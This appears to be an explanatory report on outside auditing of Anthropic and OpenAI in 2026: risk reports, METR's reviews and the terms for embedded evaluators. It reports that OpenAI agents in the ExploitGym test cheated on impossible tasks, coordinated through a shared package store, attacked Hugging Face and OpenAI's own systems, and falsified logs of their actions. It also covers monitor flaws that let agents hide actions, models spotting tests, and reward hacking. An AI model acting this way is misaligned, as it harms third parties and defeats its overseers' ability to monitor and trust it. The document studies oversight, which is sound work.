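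Companies can also rewrite their frameworks. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and the company's leadership decides, as it does for releases. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic must publish the new version, with a list of changes, no later than the day it takes effect, so the public may get no advance notice. It issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Some of the changes strengthened outside oversight, and one followed readers' comments that the definition of doubled progress was ambiguous. Frequent revision is not bad in itself, but an auditor has to check which version applied on the day of a decision.

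### Had Anthropic's models crossed the line?

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered the company's models as of 15 July. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), it was 186 pages long and raised two of its four risk ratings, though none above "low". Anthropic kept the rating for automated research at "low", but with less confidence, because the models did so well on the best task-based tests that the scores no longer distinguished between them.

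The tests had already saturated by the time of the previous report, in February. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes how Anthropic had to rely mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff to argue that the risk was very low. METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the risk report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including METR's own tests of Claude Opus 4.6 and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a whole field of research.

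METR organised its criticisms under headings similar to those Anthropic's policy sets for outside reviewers, such as analytical rigour and adequacy of information. The policy sets no pass mark for any of them. A reviewer can find the reasoning poor and still agree with the conclusion, as METR did, and Anthropic's decision stands whether or not the reviewer agrees.

In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, this time for the models of 15 July. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold for automated research, which it calls an early-warning threshold. Anthropic had written in August that it did not believe they had, as Luisa Rodriguez recounts in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better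 AI). METR's two findings are compatible, since an early warning is only useful if it comes while the risk is still low.

To see how the disagreement arose, it helps to look at the definition. Anthropic considers the threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also considers it crossed if there has been "dramatic acceleration", which has three parts:

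1. Anthropic observes or expects AI's overall capabilities to improve at twice the earlier rate.
2. It is plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to causes such as more staff or more computing power.
3. If the trend continues, it seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of progress in one. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so effective scale grows ninefold. At twice the rate, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year.

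The arithmetic is easy, but choosing the inputs takes judgment. The earlier rate is supposed to be the fastest rate of AI progress sustained over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. Someone has to decide when that help became significant and choose a measure of overall capability. In a separate assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR used an index of benchmark scores and estimated that progress since October 2025 had run at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Staff who used the company's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. The policy rules out productivity as the measure, and the gap between the two figures shows how much the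 result depends on that choice.

An estimate of 1.9 with that interval cannot settle whether progress has doubled, so the conclusion depends on who bears the burden of proof. Someone who requires proof of a doubling will conclude that the threshold has not been crossed, and someone who requires proof that there has been no doubling will conclude that it has. The policy favours Anthropic, because the threshold counts as crossed only "if we determine" that it has been. Under the October 2024 rules, staff had to make the case that a model was safely below the threshold. METR in effect applied something closer to that older standard when it said that a crossing was plausible. Its estimate also includes models that Anthropic finished after July, so it is weaker evidence about the models in the August report than about the company's position in the autumn.

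Anthropic had also changed the threshold's wording on 8 July, a week before the date the report covers. It clarified that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools made research three times faster than it would otherwise be but other sources of progress dried up, leaving the overall pace unchanged. Its reason was that the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway improvement, and in this case a steady trend may simply continue. That reading is coherent, but someone who worries that humans are losing their role in AI research would want this case to count too. In the same note, Anthropic admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

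Experts who saw more of the evidence did not agree on what it showed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that much of the material Anthropic had redacted had "multiple plausible interpretations", and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together. METR still concluded that the public Risk Report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not count herself among the assessors, read their findings alongside Anthropic's policy and thought the threshold had already been crossed, as quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it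 was hard to say exactly how much. He promised a report on where Anthropic stood against its policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

If Anthropic crosses the threshold, a heavily redacted Risk Report must undergo outside review, and the clauses about competitors apply. Anthropic itself decides whether it has crossed the threshold, even though it would bear the resulting burden.

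### Agreeing for a different reason

The misalignment section of the August report is about whether a model with aims of its own might sabotage the company's work in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. It is the most formal part of the report. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that Anthropic treated automated research and weapons less formally.

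Anthropic's argument has eight main claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning abilities they could use without anyone noticing. Another is that severe, pervasive misalignment that the company has not detected is "very unlikely". A third is that Anthropic is "somewhat likely" to prevent such misalignment, if it exists, from causing a catastrophe. Separating the claims lets a critic attack one without rejecting the whole argument, but the probabilities are still matters of judgement. If, for example, the chance of undetected misalignment is 1 per cent and safeguards would stop six cases in ten, the remaining risk is 0.4 per cent. If the chance is 5 per cent, the remaining risk is 2 per cent, and no existing test can reliably show which figure applies to a given model.

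*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's view in October. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They found the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if it existed. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

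A model that could not carry out sabotage in July may have a successor that can by December, but good evidence about a model's aims, or about the company's ability to catch sabotage, might still hold for the successor. A board that saw only the word "agree" would not know which kind of reason was behind it. The review was also fairly light. The METR team worked only from the internal version of the Risk Report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing.

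The Risk Report also includes a review of the misalignment argument, written by Anthropic's own model, Claude. Claude may well find gaps in the reasoning, but its approval is weak evidence that Claude is trustworthy.

### What tests can and cannot show

METR's doubts reflect the current limits of evaluation science. Nobody can test a model in every situation it might meet, so developers use a limited set of scenarios and hope the results generalise. OpenAI explains in *How we measure alignment* that as models improve, they get better at spotting made-up data or obstacles obviously planted to tempt them, so a scenario that fooled one generation may not fool the next. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor.

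OpenAI found that models that often reasoned about what a test was looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. One might expect the reverse, since a model that knows it is being watched could behave better. The models that scored better in testing still tended to do better in real use. Such tests may therefore be decent for ranking models by safety but poor for estimating how often a model will misbehave, and safety thresholds usually depend on that rate.

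Test results also depend on details that have little to do with danger. According to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Anthropic has warned that a score can change with the order of the answer options, or with whether a question is multiple-choice or open-ended. It also points out that a model that refuses every question about suicide would do well on a test that counts refusals, even though it would fail people in a crisis. An auditor who doesn't check what the company's test measures can therefore confirm the score and still misjudge the risk.

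### How much can an auditor vouch for?

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves.

- AAL-1 is the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mainly draw conclusions about one system, for example that a model's safeguards held up in a set of tests.
- AAL-2 requires more access to private information and less reliance on the company's word. The auditor looks at the organisation as a whole, and so could conclude something about its security or about how its staff use unreleased models.
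- AAL-3 would have the auditor take still fewer assumptions for granted across the company's systems, processes and risks.
- AAL-4 would allow the auditor to rule out the possibility that the company had deceived it in any way that mattered.

AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Every audit possible today therefore depends on the unstated assumption that the company has not hidden something important. METR's misalignment review, which relied on a single company document, belongs near the bottom of the scale. METR's work on automated research, which used 11 weeks of internal data and staff interviews, was closer to AAL-2 in depth, but it covered one kind of risk rather than the whole company.

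The levels grade the evidence behind a conclusion but don't define how much risk is acceptable. Even an AAL-4 auditor that was certain it had seen everything would have to decide whether Anthropic's argument was "strong".

A conclusion can also go out of date. METR published its findings about Anthropic's July models in October and November, and by then the company had finished training two more. Brundage and colleagues want every audit to state the conditions under which its findings hold, and they want the findings to lapse automatically when those conditions change.

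### What a management-system certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is one formal standard for AI companies. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to run its AI work. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained certification.

An auditor who certifies a company under this standard checks that the company has an AI policy, has assigned responsibilities, assesses risks and the effects of its systems on people, and keeps records. The auditor also looks for internal audits, management reviews and a process for correcting failures. The standard lists controls, and the company must state which it applies and explain why it has left out the others.

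These checks can catch real problems. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* disclosed that the company's classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests, had an eleven-month gap that Anthropic did not notice at the time. According to the report, the disclosure led Anthropic to retroactively worsen its rating for known chemical and biological weapons. A management system should include a routine check that each safeguard is switched on and working.

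But under the standard, each organisation sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. The standard contains no thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and certification does not require the auditor to test whether a model can help someone build a weapon. A company could hold a valid certificate, follow all its own procedures and still release a model that most experts would consider too dangerous. The certificate would still be accurate, because it covers how the company manages its decisions and not whether any particular decision is sound.

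### Publish the evidence or audit it?

Some researchers think auditing is premature. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), written in a personal capacity, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Cotra also argues that companies' claims about this risk are too general to verify or disprove, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions, so an auditor who confirmed them would not establish much. Cotra would prefer outside investigators to act more like scientists by forming hypotheses about the risk, finding ways to test them, and publishing as much of the evidence as possible.

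She expects three benefits. Companies could copy safety methods that work for their rivals, which is hard now because sharing details privately with a competitor is legally and socially awkward. Scientists outside the industry, who would suffer from a catastrophe but gain much less than employees from moving fast, could help set standards. And outsiders could judge the evaluators, because people who see the evidence can tell whether an investigation was careful or lenient.

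By contrast, Brundage and colleagues argue that transparency alone is not enough because so much of the evidence has to stay confidential. McCandlish made a similar point when he defended Anthropic's redactions. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but thought that publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. If he is right, some of the most informative evidence is also among the most hazardous to publish. But a company about to sell shares also has commercial reasons for secrecy, and McCandlish acknowledged that the information was commercially sensitive.

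Auditors can also be useful before the science is finished. METR noticed, without a theory of misalignment, that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". After making its criticisms, METR expected Anthropic to amend the February report. An auditor can check whether a filter was running, whether a test used the model that the company released, or whether staff followed the procedure they described. Brundage and colleagues expect standards to improve as auditors learn from what goes wrong, and want companies and auditors to start piloting the higher assurance levels before the methods are mature.

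The two positions overlap. Cotra considers verification valuable and accepts that some redaction is unavoidable, while Brundage and colleagues want auditors to publish their reasoning and choose their own measures instead of just confirming the company's. They differ mainly on whether knowledge about the risk is scarcest, as Cotra holds, or trustworthy people with access, as Brundage and colleagues hold. Events in 2026 support Cotra on the largest questions, since METR had extraordinary access to Anthropic and still could not say with confidence whether one threshold had been crossed. On narrower factual questions, such as whether a safeguard was on, the obstacle for outsiders was a lack of access.

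## Who controls what an auditor may see and publish?

An AI company can limit an outside evaluation by restricting what the evaluators see or by removing evidence from what they publish. OpenAI did both when it let outsiders investigate a serious accident in the summer of 2026. That September, Anthropic and OpenAI each promised evaluators roughly the same access as employees, but they have since kept that promise to very different degrees.

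### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026 OpenAI was running its models on ExploitGym, a test in which an AI agent has to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. Perhaps 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks were accidentally impossible, and agents given these tasks looked for ways to cheat. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they found they could leave each other messages in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and data, hoping to learn how the test's scoring worked. OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its models had also compromised parts of the company's own research systems.

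METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published on 26 August 2026, describes an investigation by three outsiders, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. OpenAI first agreed to two days on its premises at the end of July, then invited the team back twice in August, for a total of six days. The investigators spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could ask for data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves.

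The return visits changed the findings. For the first two visits, the team worked from about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. After the investigators pointed out the gaps this left, OpenAI supplied a fuller set of 1,196. The team learned only on the third visit that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage of the agents' project, was an agent that had handed out hundreds of assignments. If the investigation had ended after two days, METR might have published a mistaken account of how the agents organised themselves.

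With the fuller data, the team could reconstruct the attack day by day and show how the agents divided the work. It also found that agents had worked out how to falsify the record of their actions, and had done so in small tests in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. METR could not rule out having missed subtler tampering.

OpenAI and METR had agreed on seven questions, including one OpenAI added about whether the design of the test had contributed to the misbehaviour. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July. Its agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May, and they went on compromising OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, but both were out of scope. The scope also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its plans for repair, how the behaviour had arisen in training, and whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern. California sued OpenAI in November, and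 its attorney general called the incident one of 80 that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR's report doesn't help anyone judge that allegation, because it didn't cover whether there was a wider pattern.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes METR's proposal in late July that outsiders investigating such accidents should be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. At OpenAI, however, the team could not run the main model behind the attack. OpenAI said it had locked its own researchers out of that model too.

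The investigators also had only six days, and most transcripts were extremely long. Nobody could have read that much in the time, so they gave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that about 5 per cent of the attacking agents ran on. Wijk called its analysis "very credulous" about the rogue agents' reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. METR believes a competent human with enough time would have avoided most of the model's errors.

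Redaction did less damage than the narrow scope. OpenAI could remove any non-public information except a general account of the investigation's scope and terms. METR's private report contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public report, so METR paraphrased some of the rest. METR stated on the first page that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the text noted it.

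The investigators also knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next accident. They acknowledge that this affected judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their substantive claims. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, but a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence would not depend on companies' invitations.

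The companies that took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) approved which non-public facts METR could disclose. In a pilot review between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to probe the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. They found several flaws, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public received a broad summary. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, so readers of the summary could not tell how much had been cut.

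### The September pledges

On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow the rate at which it improves its models. The first step of his plan was embedded evaluators, who work inside the company, and he wrote that they should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". The same day, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would also embed evaluators, with "employee-like access". Days later, OpenAI added that assessors should have "editorial independence".

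Anthropic explained the purpose of such access in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Embedded evaluators can watch a model develop during training, follow decisions about how to build and release it, and talk directly to employees. This lets them check whether the company keeps its safety commitments and find problems its own staff have missed. An evaluator testing one claim about one model can do little of this.

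The companies' early negotiating positions fell short of their promises. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story published by The Indian Express, reported that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict editorial control. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. The ideas under discussion included having company staff watch the embedded teams at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. Reuters also saw an existing contract that prohibited evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

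Both companies disputed this account. Anthropic said it did not accurately describe all of the company's discussions, and that evaluators Anthropic had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. But Anthropic reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said that it normally redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions, but its pilot that summer did not let them disclose this.

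### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic sorts evaluators into three tiers, and so far only METR has reached the top one. OpenAI announced four pilots on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Its partners are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside AI models.

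| Agreement | What the evaluator examines and sees | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first tier: SecureBio | Narrow questions, at present the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August Risk Report | Findings that Anthropic approves |
| Anthropic, second tier | More information than in the first tier | Findings without approval; Anthropic can redact, and the evaluator can object publicly |
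| Anthropic, third tier: METR (six staff) | Risks, incidents and company practices, with much the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams | Findings without approval; Anthropic can redact narrow, predefined categories, and METR can object publicly |
| OpenAI: Apollo Research (six staff, four months) | Whether models might secretly work against OpenAI and whether it would notice; selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
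| OpenAI: METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of training by trial and reward; versions of the model saved along the way, and monitoring records | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| OpenAI: Transluce (six weeks) | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests; selected models, test results and safety documents | Findings, but no results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
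| OpenAI: Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Some findings; OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

Anthropic and OpenAI differ most clearly in the scope they give assessors. At Anthropic, METR can write about the company's practices in general, so it can follow up on unexpected findings. At OpenAI, each assessor starts from an agreed topic. METR can set its own priorities there, but only within one training run, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this is "less expansive" than the alignment assessment METR had proposed. OpenAI and METR have agreed in principle on a second, broader study of OpenAI's monitoring, but not yet on its scope.

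Apollo will examine four claims by OpenAI: that training did not reward models for subverting OpenAI's control, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did. These claims are important, and their precision makes them easier to refute. But UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo's access covers only the agreed claims, named models and set periods. If the worst problem is in a model that isn't named, Apollo is unlikely to see it.

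In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says its study examines how well OpenAI's tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score without doing the task properly. The two organisations intend to run a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027. It may be more revealing, because Transluce would receive information on how test results influence OpenAI's decisions to release models. OpenAI does not promise to publish its Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, so the follow-up would give outsiders a rare chance to see how the company uses its evidence.

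Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of its models from METR. Architecture can matter a good deal to safety, for instance if a new design does more of its reasoning in a form that humans can't read. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds it because evaluators may also work for other companies, but generally tries to share it after an internal check when there is a good enough reason. The embedded team of six is also kept separate from the rest of METR, including colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. This protects secrets, but it also prevents some of the people best placed to spot the team's mistakes from checking its work.

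Anthropic compares the arrangement to the resident examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but concedes that the parallel isn't perfect. The biggest difference is that the regulators' authority doesn't come from the bank, whereas METR works at Anthropic by agreement.

### Talking to employees

Employees know where to look, and they can raise problems that an evaluator would not think to cover in a document request. An engineer, for example, may mention that a monitoring tool has never worked properly. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar sus propios modelos* (2026), Anthropic's staff may share information with METR "just as" they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, apart from the excluded categories.

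At OpenAI, Apollo may speak only to employees the company has approved, though it can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). These terms may well deter an employee who wants to complain about a manager. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to talk to people it has not yet approved.

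Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee tells it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer said that a monitor was switched off for a week in September, for example, Apollo might confirm this from the monitor's logs. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report that it declined and explain how this limits the conclusions. The rule has a reasonable purpose, since employees can misremember things or know only part of a story. But it works badly for the facts that are hardest to find in records, such as whether managers dismissed a warning, because OpenAI can keep an employee's account of them out of the report by refusing to confirm it.

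### Redactions, delays and disputes

Anthropic and OpenAI both accept some limits on their power to redact. Anthropic can redact only material in categories defined in advance, and METR may state publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing the contents. OpenAI can remove the evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions and the reader's ability to assess them.

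These rules prevent a company from quietly deleting a bad result, but the company can still delete the proof, which leaves the evaluator with a claim the company can dispute. Motives are also hard to police because information that embarrasses a company is often commercially sensitive too, and the evaluator can only guess which concern led to the deletion.

OpenAI's protocols also cover disputes, disclosure periods before publication, and cooling-off periods for conflicts of interest. In computer security, responsible disclosure gives a system's owner time to fix a flaw before anyone publicizes it. This makes sense for flaws like the monitoring one that METR and Redwood found, but less so for a finding about a model's aims, which OpenAI could not patch in a few weeks and which the public might need to know about before a release.

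When an evaluator and a company cannot agree on a redaction, the evaluator's main recourse is to object publicly. METR, for example, can write that Anthropic cut too much, and customers, journalists or officials may then press Anthropic to explain. The evaluator has to do this sparingly, since it will probably want to evaluate the company again next year.

### The evidence missing from METR's November assessment

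METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research is the best test so far of how redaction affects an evaluation. It ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR saw internal data on several stages of training, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and the company's forecasts for future models. The study began before Amodei's pledge and was separate from the embedded programme, so it ran under older, looser terms that let Anthropic redact anything not already public.

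Anthropic made heavy use of its right to redact. METR explains in its redaction statement that it could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed much of the evidence METR had found most informative. Some of the cuts were hard even to describe without revealing what they covered. METR concluded that the public would have to rely on METR's judgement far more than was ideal on questions this important.

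METR assesses redactions by their effect on the reader. It discloses whether the company used its right to redact and whether the findings depended significantly on the missing material. It tries to describe each important gap in words the company will accept, and in the November report it added a table of the main evidence it could and could not discuss. It also considers whether readers could weigh the evidence and reach their own conclusions, and it judged that the November report did not allow this. METR's earlier *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* took a similar approach on a smaller scale. METR had seen five passages missing from Anthropic's public Risk Report, and it tried to mark where non-public evidence had informed its conclusions.

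A reader can still learn a good deal from the November report, but the main findings do not all deserve the same confidence.

The best-supported claim is that Anthropic's progress has sped up. METR was able to publish its figure of 1.9 times the earlier rate, and outsiders can test the models Anthropic has released. thezvi notes that one of Anthropic's own system cards had already put the figure at about 1.7, and that adding newer internal models raised it. He also points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump, with no lasting change of pace. The internal models' scores are evidence against that reading, but nobody outside Anthropic can run those models to check them. It still seems safe to conclude that Anthropic is moving faster than before.

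The cause of the acceleration is harder to verify. The Indian Express reported that METR was confident it did not come from faster growth in computing power for training, and that METR attributed most of it to AI's help with research. Checking this would require detailed figures on computing and training, which Anthropic regards as commercially sensitive. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reported that METR's researchers did not entirely agree among themselves and that the redactions kept them from giving more detailed estimates.

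Readers have the least information for judging claims about future progress. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would stop progress from speeding up further. That finding depends on how thoroughly METR looked, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. An outside economist or engineer could not check whether METR had considered a particular constraint, such as a shortage of chips.

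On the last two questions, readers have to decide how far to trust METR. One reason to trust it is that, according to thezvi, METR's team had not expected much acceleration, so it was not simply confirming what it already believed. ETV Bharat also reported that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who defended the redactions, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. His agreement is not decisive, because a company about to sell shares may not mind investors hearing that its research is speeding up.

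The Hugging Face report had the opposite strengths. OpenAI kept the questions narrow but redacted little that mattered to the answers, while Anthropic allowed a much broader question but redacted much of the evidence. A rule against excessive redaction would therefore not be enough to make evaluations informative, because a company could respond by agreeing to a narrower scope.

Anthropic's new terms may not have produced a much fuller report. The categories for redaction are now narrow and fixed in advance, but Anthropic still counts information about computing and training as sensitive. The first reports from the embedded team should show how much difference the change makes.

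### The evaluators' minimum conditions

Evaluators set out what they wanted before either company settled its terms. On 18 September the industry group AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than 100 people signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, who won the Nobel Prize in physics in 2024, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Several signatories work for evaluators and stand to gain from better terms, though all of them signed in a personal capacity.

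The letter sets five conditions:

1. Evaluators should be independent of the company, with full editorial control, and no payment should depend on their findings.
2. Companies should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them publish their disagreements.
3. Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings, evidence and terms of access, and talk to the company's board without a filter. The company may redact only through a time-limited process that protects critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security.
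4. Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, by lawsuit or by cutting off funds.
5. Evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk work, including candid one-to-one conversations, with exceptions for the data of customers and other third parties.

METR's arrangement at Anthropic comes close to the fifth condition, though it makes an exception for architecture that the letter does not. SecureBio must get approval before it publishes, which conflicts with the third condition, but Anthropic says it will consider expanding SecureBio's rights after the current review. OpenAI's pilots at least partly satisfy the second condition, since they include four organisations, but they fall well short of the fifth. Jacob Steinhardt, who runs Transluce, signed the letter two months before his organisation accepted a pilot with pre-approved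 researchers and no right to publish results about internal models. This suggests that evaluators have little bargaining power, even when they agree on what they need.

The Forum's conditions might not have prevented the redactions in METR's November report. Anthropic could plausibly have argued that the details of its research methods were a critical intellectual property interest. The right to speak to the board may be more useful. If evaluators could take the full evidence to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, someone other than the managers would see what the public can't. OpenAI's committee could also halt a release based on that evidence.

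Under OpenAI's own published principles, companies and assessors should agree on scope and access before testing, and assessors should disclose their methods and conflicts of interest and control their findings. Companies may protect sensitive information. The November pilots are mostly consistent with these principles. But OpenAI can follow them without providing the employee-like access Altman pledged, because agreeing on a scope commits it to much less.

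### The dismissals at OpenAI

Doubts about that pledge grew when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers closely involved in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for outside evaluators. The stated reason was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

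The researchers have since said they fear OpenAI is retreating from its promise. Mikita Balesni recalled that in the week he left, outside auditors were negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in scope and access. He asked colleagues why they were having those conversations when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer. Korbak called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back quietly.

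The public record does not show whether the dismissals were fair. A company can have good reason to dismiss someone who shares secrets without permission, and the three have an obvious grievance. But even justified dismissals could harm evaluations. An OpenAI employee deciding whether to tell METR about something worrying now knows that three colleagues lost their jobs over information shared with outsiders. thezvi expects a chilling effect, and the rules on approved contacts may strengthen it.

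Other critics focus on the terms of the assessments. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Evaluators who can read such messages may find concerns that nobody put in a formal document. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves both the members of the research teams and the staff they interview. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) thezvi welcomes the pilots and thinks OpenAI chose good partners, but notes that none of the four will check whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments.

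The critics are right that OpenAI has not done what Altman promised, since an employee does not need permission to talk to most colleagues. The pilots are less clearly a retreat, because OpenAI calls them a first phase and expects to deepen them.

### Why the companies want limits

Companies have serious reasons for caution, because an evaluator inside an AI company may learn how to break its safeguards, and publishing that would help attackers. Stolen or carelessly handled notes could do the same harm. These risks are a good reason to require secure computers and on-site work, and to delay publishing the details of a flaw until the company fixes it. They are a weaker reason to limit which employees an evaluator may interview, because an evaluator who hears a secret can still be bound not to publish it.

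Trade secrets are a separate problem because evaluators see several companies from the inside, and a researcher who learns a valuable training method at one may find it hard to forget at the next. Anthropic's wall within METR and OpenAI's cooling-off periods both address this risk without removing anything from a report. Redaction, by contrast, can remove information that readers need. If a new training method makes a model much more capable and also harder to monitor, a public report that omits the method cannot properly explain the danger.

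OpenAI also told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and Anthropic made the same point in September. They are right, and this explains why the first agreements differ so much. But companies and evaluators already had proposals to draw on. The Forum had published its conditions and pointed to its AEF-1 standard two months before OpenAI announced its pilots. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR had proposed private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about limits and redactions, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic adopted much of this for one evaluator, which shows that a company can offer better terms without an official standard.

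## How independent are auditors of the companies they judge?

An evaluator that has good access and can publish freely may still be lenient with a company it depends on. Fees are the most obvious tie, but an evaluator may also do other business with the company, own shares in it, have the same donors, employ its former staff or hope to be invited back. Removing one tie can leave others in place. METR, for example, refuses AI companies' money but still needs their permission to see unreleased models.

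### Fees and the choice of evaluator

Evaluators disagree about whether to take fees. METR is funded mainly by donations. According to its *Updates*, donors committed around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. METR has accepted no funding from AI companies, and it cannot take donations made or directed by employees of frontier companies. It therefore took no payment from OpenAI for investigating the Hugging Face attack. A small part of its income comes from advising the European AI Office, and the UK AI Security Institute is among its funders.

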